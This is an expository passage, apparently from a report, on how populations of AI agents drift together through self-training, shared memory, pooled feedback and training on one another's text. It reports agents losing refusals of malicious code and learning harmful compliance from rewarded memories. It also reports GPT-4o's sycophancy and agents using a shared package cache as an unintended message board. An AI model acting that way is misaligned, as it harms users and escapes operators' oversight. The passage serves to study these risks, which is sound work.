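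Agents that learn separately can still drift in the same direction if they share a learning rule and reward. Suppose every agent remembers the actions that earned high ratings and repeats them. If users tend to give higher ratings when an agent complies than when it refuses, each agent can independently learn to comply, even though the ratings come from different people and concern different tasks.

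### Self-training and memory experiments

Shao and colleagues tested several forms of learning that optimise for success at tasks. In one, Absolute Zero, a model trains without outside data by inventing coding problems and solving them. It receives rewards for correct solutions and for problems of useful difficulty. The table gives the percentage of safe responses from four Qwen2.5 models before and after this self-training. The last column gives the percentage of requests for malicious code that the two coding models refused.

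| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion parameters | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

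All 14 figures fell, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a separate run of 200 training steps on the two 7-billion-parameter models, safety declined gradually, as it would under a steady common trend.

Two other self-trained systems became less safe. One was a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained with AgentGen, which generates its own environments and planning tasks. The other, SEAgent, operates a computer and learns from exercises that become harder as it improves. On a set of 140 risky computer tasks, SEAgent's rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on tasks involving phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on those involving CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep out bots.

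Safety therefore fell overall in all six self-trained models. If each model had been equally likely to become safer or less safe, the chance of all six becoming less safe would have been 1 in 64. Counting all 14 figures in the table separately would overstate the evidence because results from the same model are not independent.

In the memory experiments, the coding agent whose refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% had stored strategies from only 50 ordinary software problems. But its instructions had changed along with its memory, from describing a helpful coding assistant to also encouraging the agent to use strategies from earlier successes. When Shao and colleagues added an instruction to treat memories only as references and decide independently, refusals recovered to 66.9%. The way the notes are presented therefore matters as well as their content, but this instruction reversed only about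 a quarter of the fall.

In another design, the experimenters wrote the memories themselves. They gave seven leading models memories of three successes and three failures in sales, customer service, medicine or finance, followed by a new request. Without memories, no model gave an unsafe response in any of the 40 cases. With them, models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded in more than 60% of cases by choosing actions that had succeeded before but harmed the user or the business. One medical agent, whose memories showed that reassurance earned good ratings, suggested deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound.

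The experimenters also let a customer service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations, testing it on ten fixed questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds lead to high ratings and began to apply that rule to other requests.

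A jump of this kind can start as independent drift and become common drift. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance every week of meeting such a customer, and that the encounter permanently lowers its value score by 40 points.

| Week | Agents that have changed | Population mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | −7 | 15 |
| 35 | 51% | −20 | 20 |
| 100 | 87% | −35 | 14 |
| 200 | 98% | −39 | 5 |

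At week 10, most agents are unchanged and a few have drifted far, so the problem looks like a few isolated faults. The spread peaks around week 35, then shrinks as the remaining agents learn the same bad lesson. By week 200, nearly every agent is at −40. Each agent changed because of its own customer, and chance determined when, but the reward pushed them all in the same direction.

Even the arrangement of steps in a system can produce a similar change. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to revise a coding system's workflow over 20 rounds to improve its performance on ordinary coding problems. The system's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow produced three answers and chose one. In the example the experimenters traced, it chose fully working malicious code over a harmless simulation because the working version was more detailed.

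These methods all rewarded task success, and none directly rewarded appropriate refusal. This is a plausible reason why the agents drifted in the same direction, though the experiments did not isolate it. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is shallow and easily eroded, and that agents rely too heavily on their own past experience. Copies of the same model would share both weaknesses.

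However, learning from experience doesn't necessarily make agents less safe. Agents with refusals in their experience have become too cautious, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that interaction on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, may not have reduced safety. In the paper's other tests, agents continued to exploit rewards and reuse unsafe tools, and safety reminders gave only superficial protection. The direction of drift seems to depend on what the agents experience and what their feedback rewards.

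### What a single run leaves out

Most of the self-training results come from one training run per starting model, so the average effect of the training can't be separated from whatever was peculiar to that run. If the 7-billion-parameter base model went through the same training again, its HarmBench score might fall by 4.5 points again, or by 2 or 10. The published results therefore can't be used to estimate how much agents in a population would vary.

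The four Absolute Zero models don't fill this gap because they differ in size and earlier training. Their HarmBench scores fell by 4.5 to 7.8 points, but the spread in these drops combines private noise with the effects of different starting points, so its small size doesn't show that a population would drift together.

SALAD-Bench has about 21,000 questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain falls of 5.7 to 9.4 points. But a larger test set only makes the measurement of one trained model more precise, and can't show how a second run would have turned out. The collapse at round 60 also comes from a single sequence of conversations, and another copy might have collapsed at round 20, or not at all. That test had only ten questions, so the measured unsafe rate could change only in steps of 10 points.

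Measuring the spread would require many copies of one model to learn separately under the same rule. If the results are roughly bell-shaped, the standard error of an estimated standard deviation is about the standard deviation divided by √(2(n − 1)), where n is the number of copies. The estimate is typically off by half its value with three copies and by a quarter with nine. Six results that agree in direction are good evidence of a common trend across these training methods, but they leave the amount of independent drift almost entirely unknown.

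### When noise alone lowers the average

A population's average refusal rate can fall even if learning pushes agents equally toward refusing more and refusing less, because the rate can't exceed 100%. An agent that already refuses 99% of harmful requests can improve by only one percentage point but can get worse by as much as 99.

A simple model makes this precise. Suppose each agent has a hidden score h, which can take any value, and refuses a harmful request with probability

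p = 1/(1 + e^(−h)).

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A hidden score of 5 gives a refusal rate of 99.3%. Raising the score by 3 increases the rate to 99.97%, a gain of 0.6 percentage points, while lowering it by 3 reduces the rate to 88.1%, a loss of 11.2 points. If two agents start at 5 and one rises by 3 while the other falls by 3, their average hidden score is still 5, but their average refusal rate falls from 99.3% to 94.0%.

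Suppose every agent in a large population starts with a hidden score of 5, and each agent's score receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 every week. After 100 weeks, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, and the average refusal rate across the population is 92.4%.

| Week | Mean hidden score | Standard deviation of hidden scores | Average refusal rate |
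|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 99.3% |
| 25 | 5 | 1.5 | 98.2% |
| 50 | 5 | 2.1 | 96.3% |
| 100 | 5 | 3.0 | 92.4% |

Nothing is pushing all the agents towards compliance on the hidden scale, although an operator who saw only the last column would probably conclude that something was. Most of the fall in refusals comes from a minority of agents. The typical agent still refuses 99.3% of requests, but about 17% of agents refuse less than 90% and about 5% refuse less than half.

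The median refusal rate helps to distinguish symmetric noise from a common push. The logistic function preserves the order of the agents, so the agent with the median logit also has the median refusal rate. Symmetric noise therefore leaves the median at 99.3%, whereas a common push would lower it.

The effect also occurs in agents that start further from 100%. With the same noise, a population that starts at 80% falls to an average of about 66%, and one that starts at 0.7% rises to 7.6%. A population that starts at 50% stays there, because gains and losses are symmetric around that point. Averaging several models' weights can also turn random variation into a systematic error, through a different mechanism.

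Whether the population mean stays constant under independent drift therefore depends on the scale on which noise is added. The earlier calculations added noise directly to the value score, so the mean stayed near zero. If noise acts on a hidden score, the mean value score can fall even without a common trend in the underlying disposition. The logistic form is an assumption, and nobody has established which scale best describes learning in deployed agents.

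The harm is real under either explanation. In the example, the share of harmful requests that agents fail to refuse rises about 11-fold, from 0.7% to 7.6%. The operator needs the refusal rate to judge the danger, and needs the hidden score, or at least the median, to work out the cause.

Noise on a limited scale poorly explains the drops in refusal rate that Shao and colleagues measured. Symmetric noise would need a standard deviation of more than 40 on the hidden scale to lower a population's average from 99.4% to 54.4%. The shape of the scale also can't explain why all six self-trained models became less safe. The refusal rate rises with the hidden score, so symmetric noise would make some agents safer and others less safe on both scales.

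## Shared updates, shared memory and common feedback

Agents that never communicate can drift in the same direction because they started as copies of one model and learn under the same rule. A shared channel that carries one influence to many agents also causes common drift, and does so more directly. Four such channels matter for deployed systems: central model updates, a common source of feedback, a memory store that several agents use, and text that some models write and others later train on.

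Any of these three channels can carry a common shock or a common trend. One faulty release or one misleading note acts as a shock because it moves every attached agent once, in a direction nobody predicted. A bias that persists in the channel acts as a trend. The difference matters when an operator repairs the fault. Suppose that in week 50 an update raises every value score in one population by 5 points, while in another population a new rating rule starts to raise every score by 0.1 points a week. By week 100 both populations are at +5. Withdrawing the update removes all 5 points. Restoring the old rating rule only stops the rise, and the agents stay at +5 unless something else moves them back.

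### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to agree with and please users. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company develops many small changes to its training process separately, tests them and combines them into one new model. Training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together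 they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

OpenAI then began switching users to the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

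OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The same kind of rating was therefore used both to train the model and to judge the results, so a model that had learned to win approval would probably pass. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable user data.

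This was a common shock in its timing, with one jump for everyone and one jump back, but repeated updates with the same cause could have produced a common trend. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the change to too much focus on short-term feedback. If users keep preferring agreeable answers, each later update trained the same way would probably push the model further in that direction. OpenAI stopped after one, so the episode can't show how far the trend would have gone. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports a measured size for the change.

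OpenAI's staff chose the reward signals for the GPT-4o update, trained one new model and decided to release it. Copies of GPT-4o were not learning on their own from their conversations. The case is therefore good evidence of how quickly a central update can change the behaviour of every copy, but weak evidence of what unsupervised agents would learn. Cursor's frequent retraining of Composer is closer to continual learning, although people still design the reward and test each version.

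Users can experience a common update differently. OpenAI saw cases in which memory of a particular user made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general. In the four-term model, the update would be a common shock, and any extra effect of one user's memory would add to the spread.

### How pooled feedback keeps a shared bias

When a company trains one model on the ratings of many users, their unusual tastes largely cancel and the tastes they share remain.

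Suppose that training a model on one user's ratings would change its value score by an amount that varies between users, with a mean of 0.05 points towards agreement and a standard deviation of 1 point. For a single user, this shared bias is a twentieth of the standard deviation. If training averages the ratings of 10,000 independent users, the standard deviation falls to 1/√10,000, or 0.01 points, while the bias stays at 0.05 points, five times as large. With a million users, the bias is 50 times the standard deviation. Collecting ratings from more users makes the update more predictable but does not remove the bias.

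Agents can receive feedback from a common source without a central update. An operator could let a thousand agents keep their own memories and have one AI judge score all their work. The judge's preferences would reach every agent, although an agent with many tasks would pick them up sooner than one with few. A constant preference would act as a common trend. If the operator replaced the judge, the trend would change for the whole population on the same day, but the agents' value scores would change only as they learned.

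Using several AI judges would help less than it would if their errors were independent. AI judges tend to make the same errors, so agents with different judges would still receive partly the same feedback.

### One biased entry in a shared memory

A memory store can pass a bias from one agent to another without any change to the model. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) tested this with a preference for long answers, which is easy to measure.

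A source agent wrote four answers to each of a set of open-ended questions. An evaluator that favoured length scored them, and the highest-scoring answer to each question went into the memory store. This selection changed the stored text only slightly, with answers averaging 298 words, compared with 290 when a neutral evaluator chose.

A second agent then received a new question. A search program found the five most similar entries in the store and placed them in the agent's context, so the agent had the selected answers as examples. Nobody rewarded this agent for length, so any preference for longer answers had to come from the entries.

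To measure the effect, Liu ran the second agent once with the biased store and once with a store that the neutral evaluator had filled, then calculated the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of evaluator scores. This distance is the average amount by which the scores in one set would have to move to match the other set. A distance of zero means that the bias had no measurable effect.

| Model and bias | Distance between biased and neutral stores | Runs |
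|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Chat, length | 13.18 (95% interval 9.05 to 21.10) | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, length | 0.00 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, length | 0.00 | 1 |
| Authority, all controlled runs | 0.00 | 15 |

The length bias passed through the store in one older model but not in either of two newer ones. The authority bias, a preference for phrases such as "studies show", didn't pass through in any controlled run. The paper's abstract also gives a distance of 11.45 for authority, but that figure comes from a single exploratory run that later experiments failed to reproduce.

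Even the positive result is hard to interpret. The neutral evaluator's scores run from 0 to 1, so no distance between them could be as large as 13.18, and the figure is better evidence that there was an effect than of its size. Other experiments in the same paper with a wholly biased store give 9.7 and 6.82. The zeros for authority also need caution, because in preliminary runs all the candidate answers received similar scores however many authority phrases they contained. The evaluator may therefore have had little to select on.

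It would be risky to conclude that newer models are safe from misleading memories in general. Answer length is a superficial feature, and a capable model may simply have settled habits about it. In Shao and colleagues' tests, misleading memories did lead GPT-5 and other leading models into harmful choices, although those memories were invented, while Liu's store contained what an agent had produced.

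For DeepSeek V4-Chat, the distance rose from 1.2 when 20% of the entries in the store were biased to 9.7 when all of them were. The search returned biased entries roughly in proportion to their number, and at 20% they made up 23% of what it found. If the search picks entries independently at that rate, an agent that retrieves five sees at least one biased entry about 73% of the time, so a small proportion of bad entries can reach most tasks.

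Many memory systems also merge and summarise their entries, which can change a bias before it reaches other agents. When a language model summarised the store, the effect of the length bias fell from 13.18 to 2.03, probably because summaries shorten long answers. But summarising raised the number of authority phrases per 100 words of stored text from 3.2 to 5.1. A firm that relies on summaries to clean its agents' memory may therefore dilute some biases and concentrate others.

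A new entry in a shared store can change agents' test scores before most of them have used it in their work. Suppose a thousand agents share a store, each does 20 tasks a day, and a new entry is relevant to one task in fifty. About a third of the agents will have used the entry after one day, and about 87% after five days. But if the questions on a fixed test cause the search program to retrieve the entry, every agent's value score shifts as soon as the entry is in the store.

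A single entry of this kind is a common shock to the agents that use the store. If an evaluator keeps favouring the same kind of entry, biased entries make up a growing share of the store and produce a trend instead.

### Do agents use a common store unprompted?

Shared memory can spread something between agents only if they write to it and read what others have written. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this without being told that the memory is shared or that other agents exist.

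Each trial had four copies of one model working on short arithmetic tasks, two of which depended on each other. In one trial, one agent had to sum the digits of 659838, which gives 39, and another had to sum the digits of 861298, which gives 34. The correct answer for both agents was the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. Each agent could list, read and write entries in a store that its instructions described as a convenience for its own work. The instructions also told it to check its workspace again before submitting an answer.

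With GPT-6 Astra, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 trials. A second researcher in the same group, who rebuilt the system from a written protocol, got 47 of 50. In the control condition, each agent had a private store, with the same instructions and commands. Success fell to 0 of 50 in both versions, so the agents had been getting the missing number from the shared store.

The agents were probably making notes for themselves rather than trying to send messages, since GPT-6 Astra wrote its half of the calculation into the store in all 50 trials whether the store was shared or private. Another agent then found the notes useful. When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed the instruction to check the workspace again, the number of trials in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 to 1 in both versions of the system. Most agents had looked at the store at the start, found it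 empty and never returned.

The models differed more in how often they wrote to the store than in how readily they read from it. In the main experiment's original version, the relevant agents wrote to the store in 9 of 50 trials with Claude Sonnet 5 and in none of 100 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the experimenters put the missing number there in advance, both models found it and gave the right answer in at least 48 of 50 trials, so an agent that never writes to a shared memory can still use what it finds there. Across all the models in the main experiment, when a listing showed an agent an entry written by another agent, the agent then read from the store in 493 of 501 trials.

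Some of the sharing happened by accident. In one trial, two agents saved different answers under the same name, and the second answer replaced the first. When the first agent looked up its result, it found 77 instead of 52. It could check the arithmetic, so it noticed the mistake and submitted 52. A note that users dislike confirmation questions would be harder to check. The entries didn't record who wrote them, so an agent that found such a note under a name it had used would have little reason to doubt it.

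In these trials, the agents accessed a common store and used its contents. The trials don't show any change in values, since the agents exchanged numbers and Abrahamsson and colleagues didn't test their dispositions before or afterwards. The success rates also depend on the wording. When the second researcher wrote new instructions and tasks, GPT-6 Astra's success fell to 13 of 50, although a different reasoning-effort setting may have contributed.

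The practical difficulty for an operator is knowing which channels exist. The study followed a July 2026 incident in which agents found one another through a shared cache of software packages and used it as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep their test environments separate. An operator who listed only the official memory stores would have missed this channel.

### Eight models and one pool of text

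Models can also influence one another when they train on each other's text. Language models write a growing share of the text on the web, so future models will learn partly from the output of present ones. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) followed eight models through this process for five generations.

The models came from six organisations and had between 1 and 3 billion parameters. In each generation, every model continued short prompts taken from human text. The experimenters mixed the results into a pool of 2,100 texts, with each model supplying an eighth in the basic version. They then trained every model on the whole pool, starting from its original weights, and used the trained models to write the next generation's text. Only text passed from one generation to the next, but this was enough for changes to accumulate despite the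 restarts.

To track the changes, Liu and Han used a text encoder, a separate model that maps each text to a point in a space with many dimensions. Texts that the encoder treats as similar lie close together. A model's position was the average position of 800 texts, and its drift was the distance from its starting position. Distances are given in thousandths of cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two positions. Spread here means the average distance between pairs of models, not the standard deviation of value scores.

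| Generation | Mean drift | Spread | Co-movement cosine | Function words per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.7 | | 211 |
| 1 | 15.3 | 4.6 | 0.87 | 154 |
| 2 | 35.6 | 10.0 | 0.91 | 115 |
| 3 | 54.9 | 11.2 | 0.94 | 95 |
| 4 | 71.8 | 9.4 | 0.96 | 83 |
| 5 | 83.0 | 8.4 | 0.97 | 78 |
| 10 | 97.8 | 9.9 | 0.97 | 74 |

Mean drift reached 83 in five generations, while the spread peaked at 11.2. Cosine distance grows with the square of straight-line distance, so the ratio of these figures exaggerates the contrast. By straight-line distance, the models typically moved about 2.7 times as far from their starting points as they ever were from one another. The spread started at 7.7 because the models were different, whereas copies of one model would start at zero.

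The co-movement cosine measures whether the models moved in the same direction. For each model, it is the cosine of the angle between that model's change in position since the start and the average change of the other seven. It is 1 if the two changes point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The average over the eight models was 0.97, an angle of about 14 degrees. Unrelated movements in a space with so many dimensions would give a value close to 0.

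This common movement looks like a trend. Liu and Han repeated the experiment once with different random choices, and the models' movements in the two runs agreed in direction with an average cosine of 0.993. If chance had set the direction early on and the pool had then spread it to every model, the second run should have moved in a different direction. However, the drift grew by 83 in the first five generations and by only 15 in the next five, so a fixed push of m per generation would describe the whole period poorly.

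### Style, sampling rules and the choice of encoder

The experiment measured writing style and did not directly measure values. The models used longer words and fewer function words, such as "the", "of" and "in". By the fifth generation, many of their texts ended in strings of loosely related words. A model could write like this without becoming more or less willing to refuse a harmful request.

The direction of the drift came from two penalties applied to all eight models as they generated text. A repetition penalty reduced the probability of tokens a model had already used, and a frequency penalty reduced it further with each use. Function words are repeated more than other words, so the penalties removed them disproportionately. Training on the resulting text taught the models to use fewer function words, and the penalties then removed even more of them. When Liu and Han turned off both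 penalties, the rate of function words rose from 302 to 339 per thousand over four generations. The models also began to repeat themselves, and a filter for repetitive text eventually rejected about half of their output.

A seemingly harmless setting thus became a common trend because each generation learned from the last one's output. The experiment doesn't show how much of the agreement between models depended on the shared pool, because no version had each model train only on its own text. All the models wrote under the same penalties, so each might have lost its function words even without the pool, much as the separately self-trained models in Shao and colleagues' tests all became less safe.

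Whether the models appear to have become more alike depends on the encoder used to compare their texts. With DeBERTa-v3, which the main results use, the spread rose from 7.7 before training to 8.4 after five generations. With all-mpnet-base-v2, an encoder trained to compare meaning, the spread of the same texts fell from 101 to 21. The two encoders gave much closer results for common movement, for which the second gave a co-movement cosine of 0.89. A claim that a population has converged is therefore less secure than a claim that it has moved together, at least until someone repeats the measurement in another way.

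### Who writes the pool

If one company's models write most of the text that other models learn from, the others might become more like them. Liu and Han tested this by varying the share of the pool that came from Phi-2, the model whose initial text differed most from the rest. They also tried two other dominant models and added human text to some pools. The last column compares each run with a second run of the equal-share version.

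| Who writes the pool | Mean drift after 5 generations | Generations behind equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 83.0 and 82.5 | |
| Phi-2 28% | 80.0 and 73.9 | 0.1 and 0.7 |
| Phi-2 50% | 66.5 and 63.4 | 0.8 and 1.3 |
| Phi-2 90% | 38.7 and 40.8 | 2.7 and 2.5 |
| SmolLM2 50% | 77.5 and 75.0 | 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Qwen3 50% | 93.9 and 94.3 | at least 0.2 ahead in both |
| Human text 25%, Phi-2 37.5% | 53.3 | 1.5 |
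| Human text 50%, Phi-2 25% | 38.9 | 2.4 |

A larger share for Phi-2 never brought the other models closer to it than equal shares did. It mainly slowed the population's drift. With Phi-2 writing 90% of the pool, the population drifted less than half as far as in the equal-share run, and most of the difference between the two runs was delay along the same path. The models also left that path to some extent, but their departures pointed more clearly towards Phi-2 than towards any other model only at 90%, and that result wasn't confirmed with the second encoder.

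The dominant model's own pace probably explains the difference. Phi-2 drifted slowly when it wrote most of the pool, so the other models kept training on text from an early stage of drift. Qwen3 drifted about as fast as it did under equal shares, and its dominance didn't slow the others. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only three dominant models.

Human text had a similar effect. The fairest baseline is the pool in which Phi-2 wrote half, because the versions with human text kept the same proportions among the models. Replacing a quarter of that pool with human writing reduced the drift by 20%, and replacing half reduced it by 42%. The models still moved in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.96 between the half-human version and the version without human text. Fresh human text therefore weakened the common trend without removing its cause. Each amount was tested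 in only one run, and the texts came from a single collection.

An operator might try the same approach with agents that learn from a shared stock of examples, by adding new examples from people in every round. The results for style suggest that this would slow a common change in values without changing its direction, but nobody has tested it.

### Earlier work on models that share text

Most studies of training on generated text follow a single model that learns repeatedly from its own output. Rare kinds of text disappear first, then quality declines, a process called model collapse. Liu and Han compare their results with the few studies of several models that learn from one another or from parts of the same corpus.

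Two of these found convergence. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), Vu, Reeves and Wenger trained models on one another's text for fifteen generations, and their outputs became more alike. In *LLM web dynamics* (2025), Wang, Horiguchi and colleagues found the same in models that drew on a shared retrieval memory. Spread fell from 101 to 21 under Liu and Han's second encoder, which agrees with both studies, but stayed flat under DeBERTa-v3, so different measures may explain part of the disagreement between experiments.

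The experiments also differ in whether influence accumulates inside the models. Vu and colleagues continued training each model from its previous weights, so what it learned from the others in one generation remained in the next. The shared memory in Wang and colleagues' experiment also exposed models to one another repeatedly. Liu and Han returned every model to its original weights and gave it one light round of training, so earlier influence survived only in the pool. They suspect that models will converge on a dominant supplier only if its influence can build up, and they note that heavier training might have changed their result. Agents that keep their weights or memories from week to week are more like the models in Vu and colleagues' and Wang and colleagues' experiments.

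Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, split a fixed corpus among models and found that using fewer models made them collapse faster. This is compatible with the finding that concentration slows drift, because each of their models trained on a separate part of the corpus, so using fewer models removed some of the variety between them. In Liu and Han's experiment, all eight models always read the whole pool, so a dominant supplier changed what they read without reducing their number.

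Which models learn from which can matter more than how much any one model contributes. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When does model collapse occur in structured interactive learning?*, represent a population as a network, with links running from models that write text to models that train on it, and prove that the network's structure determines which models collapse. Every model in Liu and Han's experiment learned from every other, so their results cover only the most connected case. A firm whose departments share only some of their text would have a sparser network, and its agents might not drift together.

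## Agents that learn from one another

Agents that see one another's work and learn from it can drift together, even without a central update, a shared store or a common pool of training text. The four-term model leaves out this effect.

### How a chance choice spreads

Naming games give the clearest account of this process. In these games, agents repeatedly choose a name for the same object and see what others chose. The names are arbitrary, so no agent has a reason to prefer one over another. Tanaka models these games using Quantized Simplex Gossip.

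Each agent has a belief, which is a list of probabilities, one for each of K possible names. ("Simplex" is the mathematical term for the set of all such lists.) In each interaction, chance picks a speaker and a listener. The speaker draws m names at random according to its belief and sends them. Here m is the number of samples in a message and has nothing to do with the common trend m of the earlier model. The listener then moves its belief part of the way towards the message:

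new belief = (1 − α) × old belief + α × message.

The message is the share of each name among the m draws, and α, between 0 and 1, is the listener's learning rate.

Suppose 1,000 agents choose between "Dog" and "Cat". Each message is a single name, α is 0.2, and every agent starts at 50% for each name. The first speaker picks "Dog" at random, but its listener learns from the choice as if it were evidence, raising its belief in "Dog" to 60%. That listener is now more likely to say "Dog" when it speaks, and any agent that hears it say "Dog" will shift toward "Dog" too.

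The coin toss matters because a name carries less information than a belief. If the speaker could send its whole belief, "50% Dog, 50% Cat", the listener's belief would not change, and an evenly split population would stay that way. A single drawn name equals the belief on average but adds random error. Tanaka proves that this error makes an even split unstable. He measures agreement by squaring the population's average probability for each name and adding the squares, which gives 1/K for an even split and 1 for unanimity. From an even split, each interaction raises this measure by an average of α²(1 − 1/K)/(mN²). Longer messages contain less random error, so they raise it by less.

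### Agreement with a wandering mean

The table compares two versions of the 1,000-agent example, one in which each agent learns only from its own draws and one in which agents learn from one another. The second pair of columns follows from Tanaka's equations for the average change per interaction, and the first pair applies the same update rule to agents in isolation. One round is 1,000 interactions, so each agent learns about once a round. All figures are percentage points of belief in "Dog".

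| Rounds | Alone: mean's typical distance from 50% | Alone: spread | Copying: mean's typical distance from 50% | Copying: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 50 | 3 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 50 | 10 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 50 | 30 | 13 |
| 100,000 | 1.6 | 50 | 50 | 2 |

Agents that learn from themselves soon become certain of one name, about half of them of "Dog" and half of "Cat". This is the most extreme form of independent drift, because the agents end up far apart while their mean hardly moves. When agents learn from one another, they never spread far apart, because each message pulls the listener back towards the others. But nothing pulls the population back to 50%, so its mean keeps drifting until nearly every agent is certain of the same name.

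The copying population is less spread out after 10,000 rounds than after 100, but its mean has moved about nine times as far. The agents agree most closely at the end, when the mean has moved as far as it can.

### How long luck takes

Large populations take a long time to reach agreement by chance. One message can move the population mean by at most α/N, and random steps partly cancel, so the number of steps needed to cover a given distance grows with the square of N/α. In Tanaka's approximation, the time to consensus is proportional to mN²/α² interactions, or mN/α² rounds. With α = 0.2 and one name per message, this typical time is 200 rounds for 8 agents and 20,000 rounds for 800.

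Tanaka tested the scaling on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent could see the last ten names it had received and chose among three made-up five-letter names, with no reward for agreeing. Population size N ranged from 2 to 32 agents, with five runs at each size. With both models, the early growth in agreement fell roughly as 1/N², and the number of interactions before consensus rose roughly as N². A run reached consensus when its agreement measure passed 0.9, which corresponds to about 95% of choices going to one name. In a separate test, four GPT-4o agents chose among ten names and sent m names per message, with m from one to four. Their early drift fell in proportion to 1/m, as predicted.

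The evidence is weakest for the largest populations. Runs stopped after 30 rounds, and the average consensus time includes only runs that were above the threshold at the end, so it omits any slower runs. Tanaka also has no proof that agents with α below 1 ever agree completely, although simulated populations tend to settle on a winner.

### When a small bias decides the outcome

Speakers may not be perfectly neutral. Tanaka represents a slight preference for one of two names by h, which multiplies the odds of choosing that name by e^h. With h = 0.01, a speaker whose belief is evenly split chooses the favoured name 50.25% of the time. If the population starts evenly split, the probability that the favoured name eventually wins is approximately

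1/(1 + exp(−mNh/α)).

With m = 1 and α = 0.2, the result depends on the number of agents as follows.

| Agents | mNh/α | Chance that the favoured name wins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 20 | 1 | 73% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 800 | 40 | practically 100% |

The bias is present in every message, so it moves the mean equally fast in a population of any size. The random errors cancel better in larger populations. Bias overtakes random error as the main source of drift in the mean at around α/(mh) agents, which is 20 in this example. Random error matters more when agents learn faster, so raising α to 0.8 moves the crossover to 80 agents. Sending five names per message instead of one lowers it from 20 to 4.

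GPT-4o agents showed the same crossover when choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied from run to run with 8 agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800.

A large population therefore follows its bias more predictably than a small one does. In the example with 800 agents, the bias would take about 1,500 rounds to raise the average belief in the favoured name from 50% to 95%, far fewer than the 20,000 rounds typical of luck alone. A tester would need about 160,000 independent choices from a single agent to detect the same bias at two standard errors. In the four-term model, luck amplified by copying behaves like a series of common shocks, while a shared bias produces a common trend.

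Chance has more influence on the outcome when the agents are divided into small groups. If a firm ran 100 separate groups of eight, the agents within each group would agree on a name, but about 60 groups would settle on the favoured name and about 40 on the other.

### Biases that appear only through interaction

The formula assumes that h is known. Two sets of experiments show that the obvious way to measure h, testing one agent before it has met any others, can give the wrong answer.

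In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game in random pairs. In each game, both agents chose one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. Agents could see their last five games, but their instructions did not mention a wider population. With three of the four models tested, all the agents were using the same letter by round 15.

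The experimenters then reduced the choice to Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 70B chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third game, the figure was 56.3%, and populations went on to favour M. The bias came from an uneven response to failure. After two mismatches, agents that had last tried Q switched to M 85% of the time, while those that had last tried M switched to Q only 45% of the time. A test at launch would have found no preference, even though the way the model reacted to its partners would move the population towards M.

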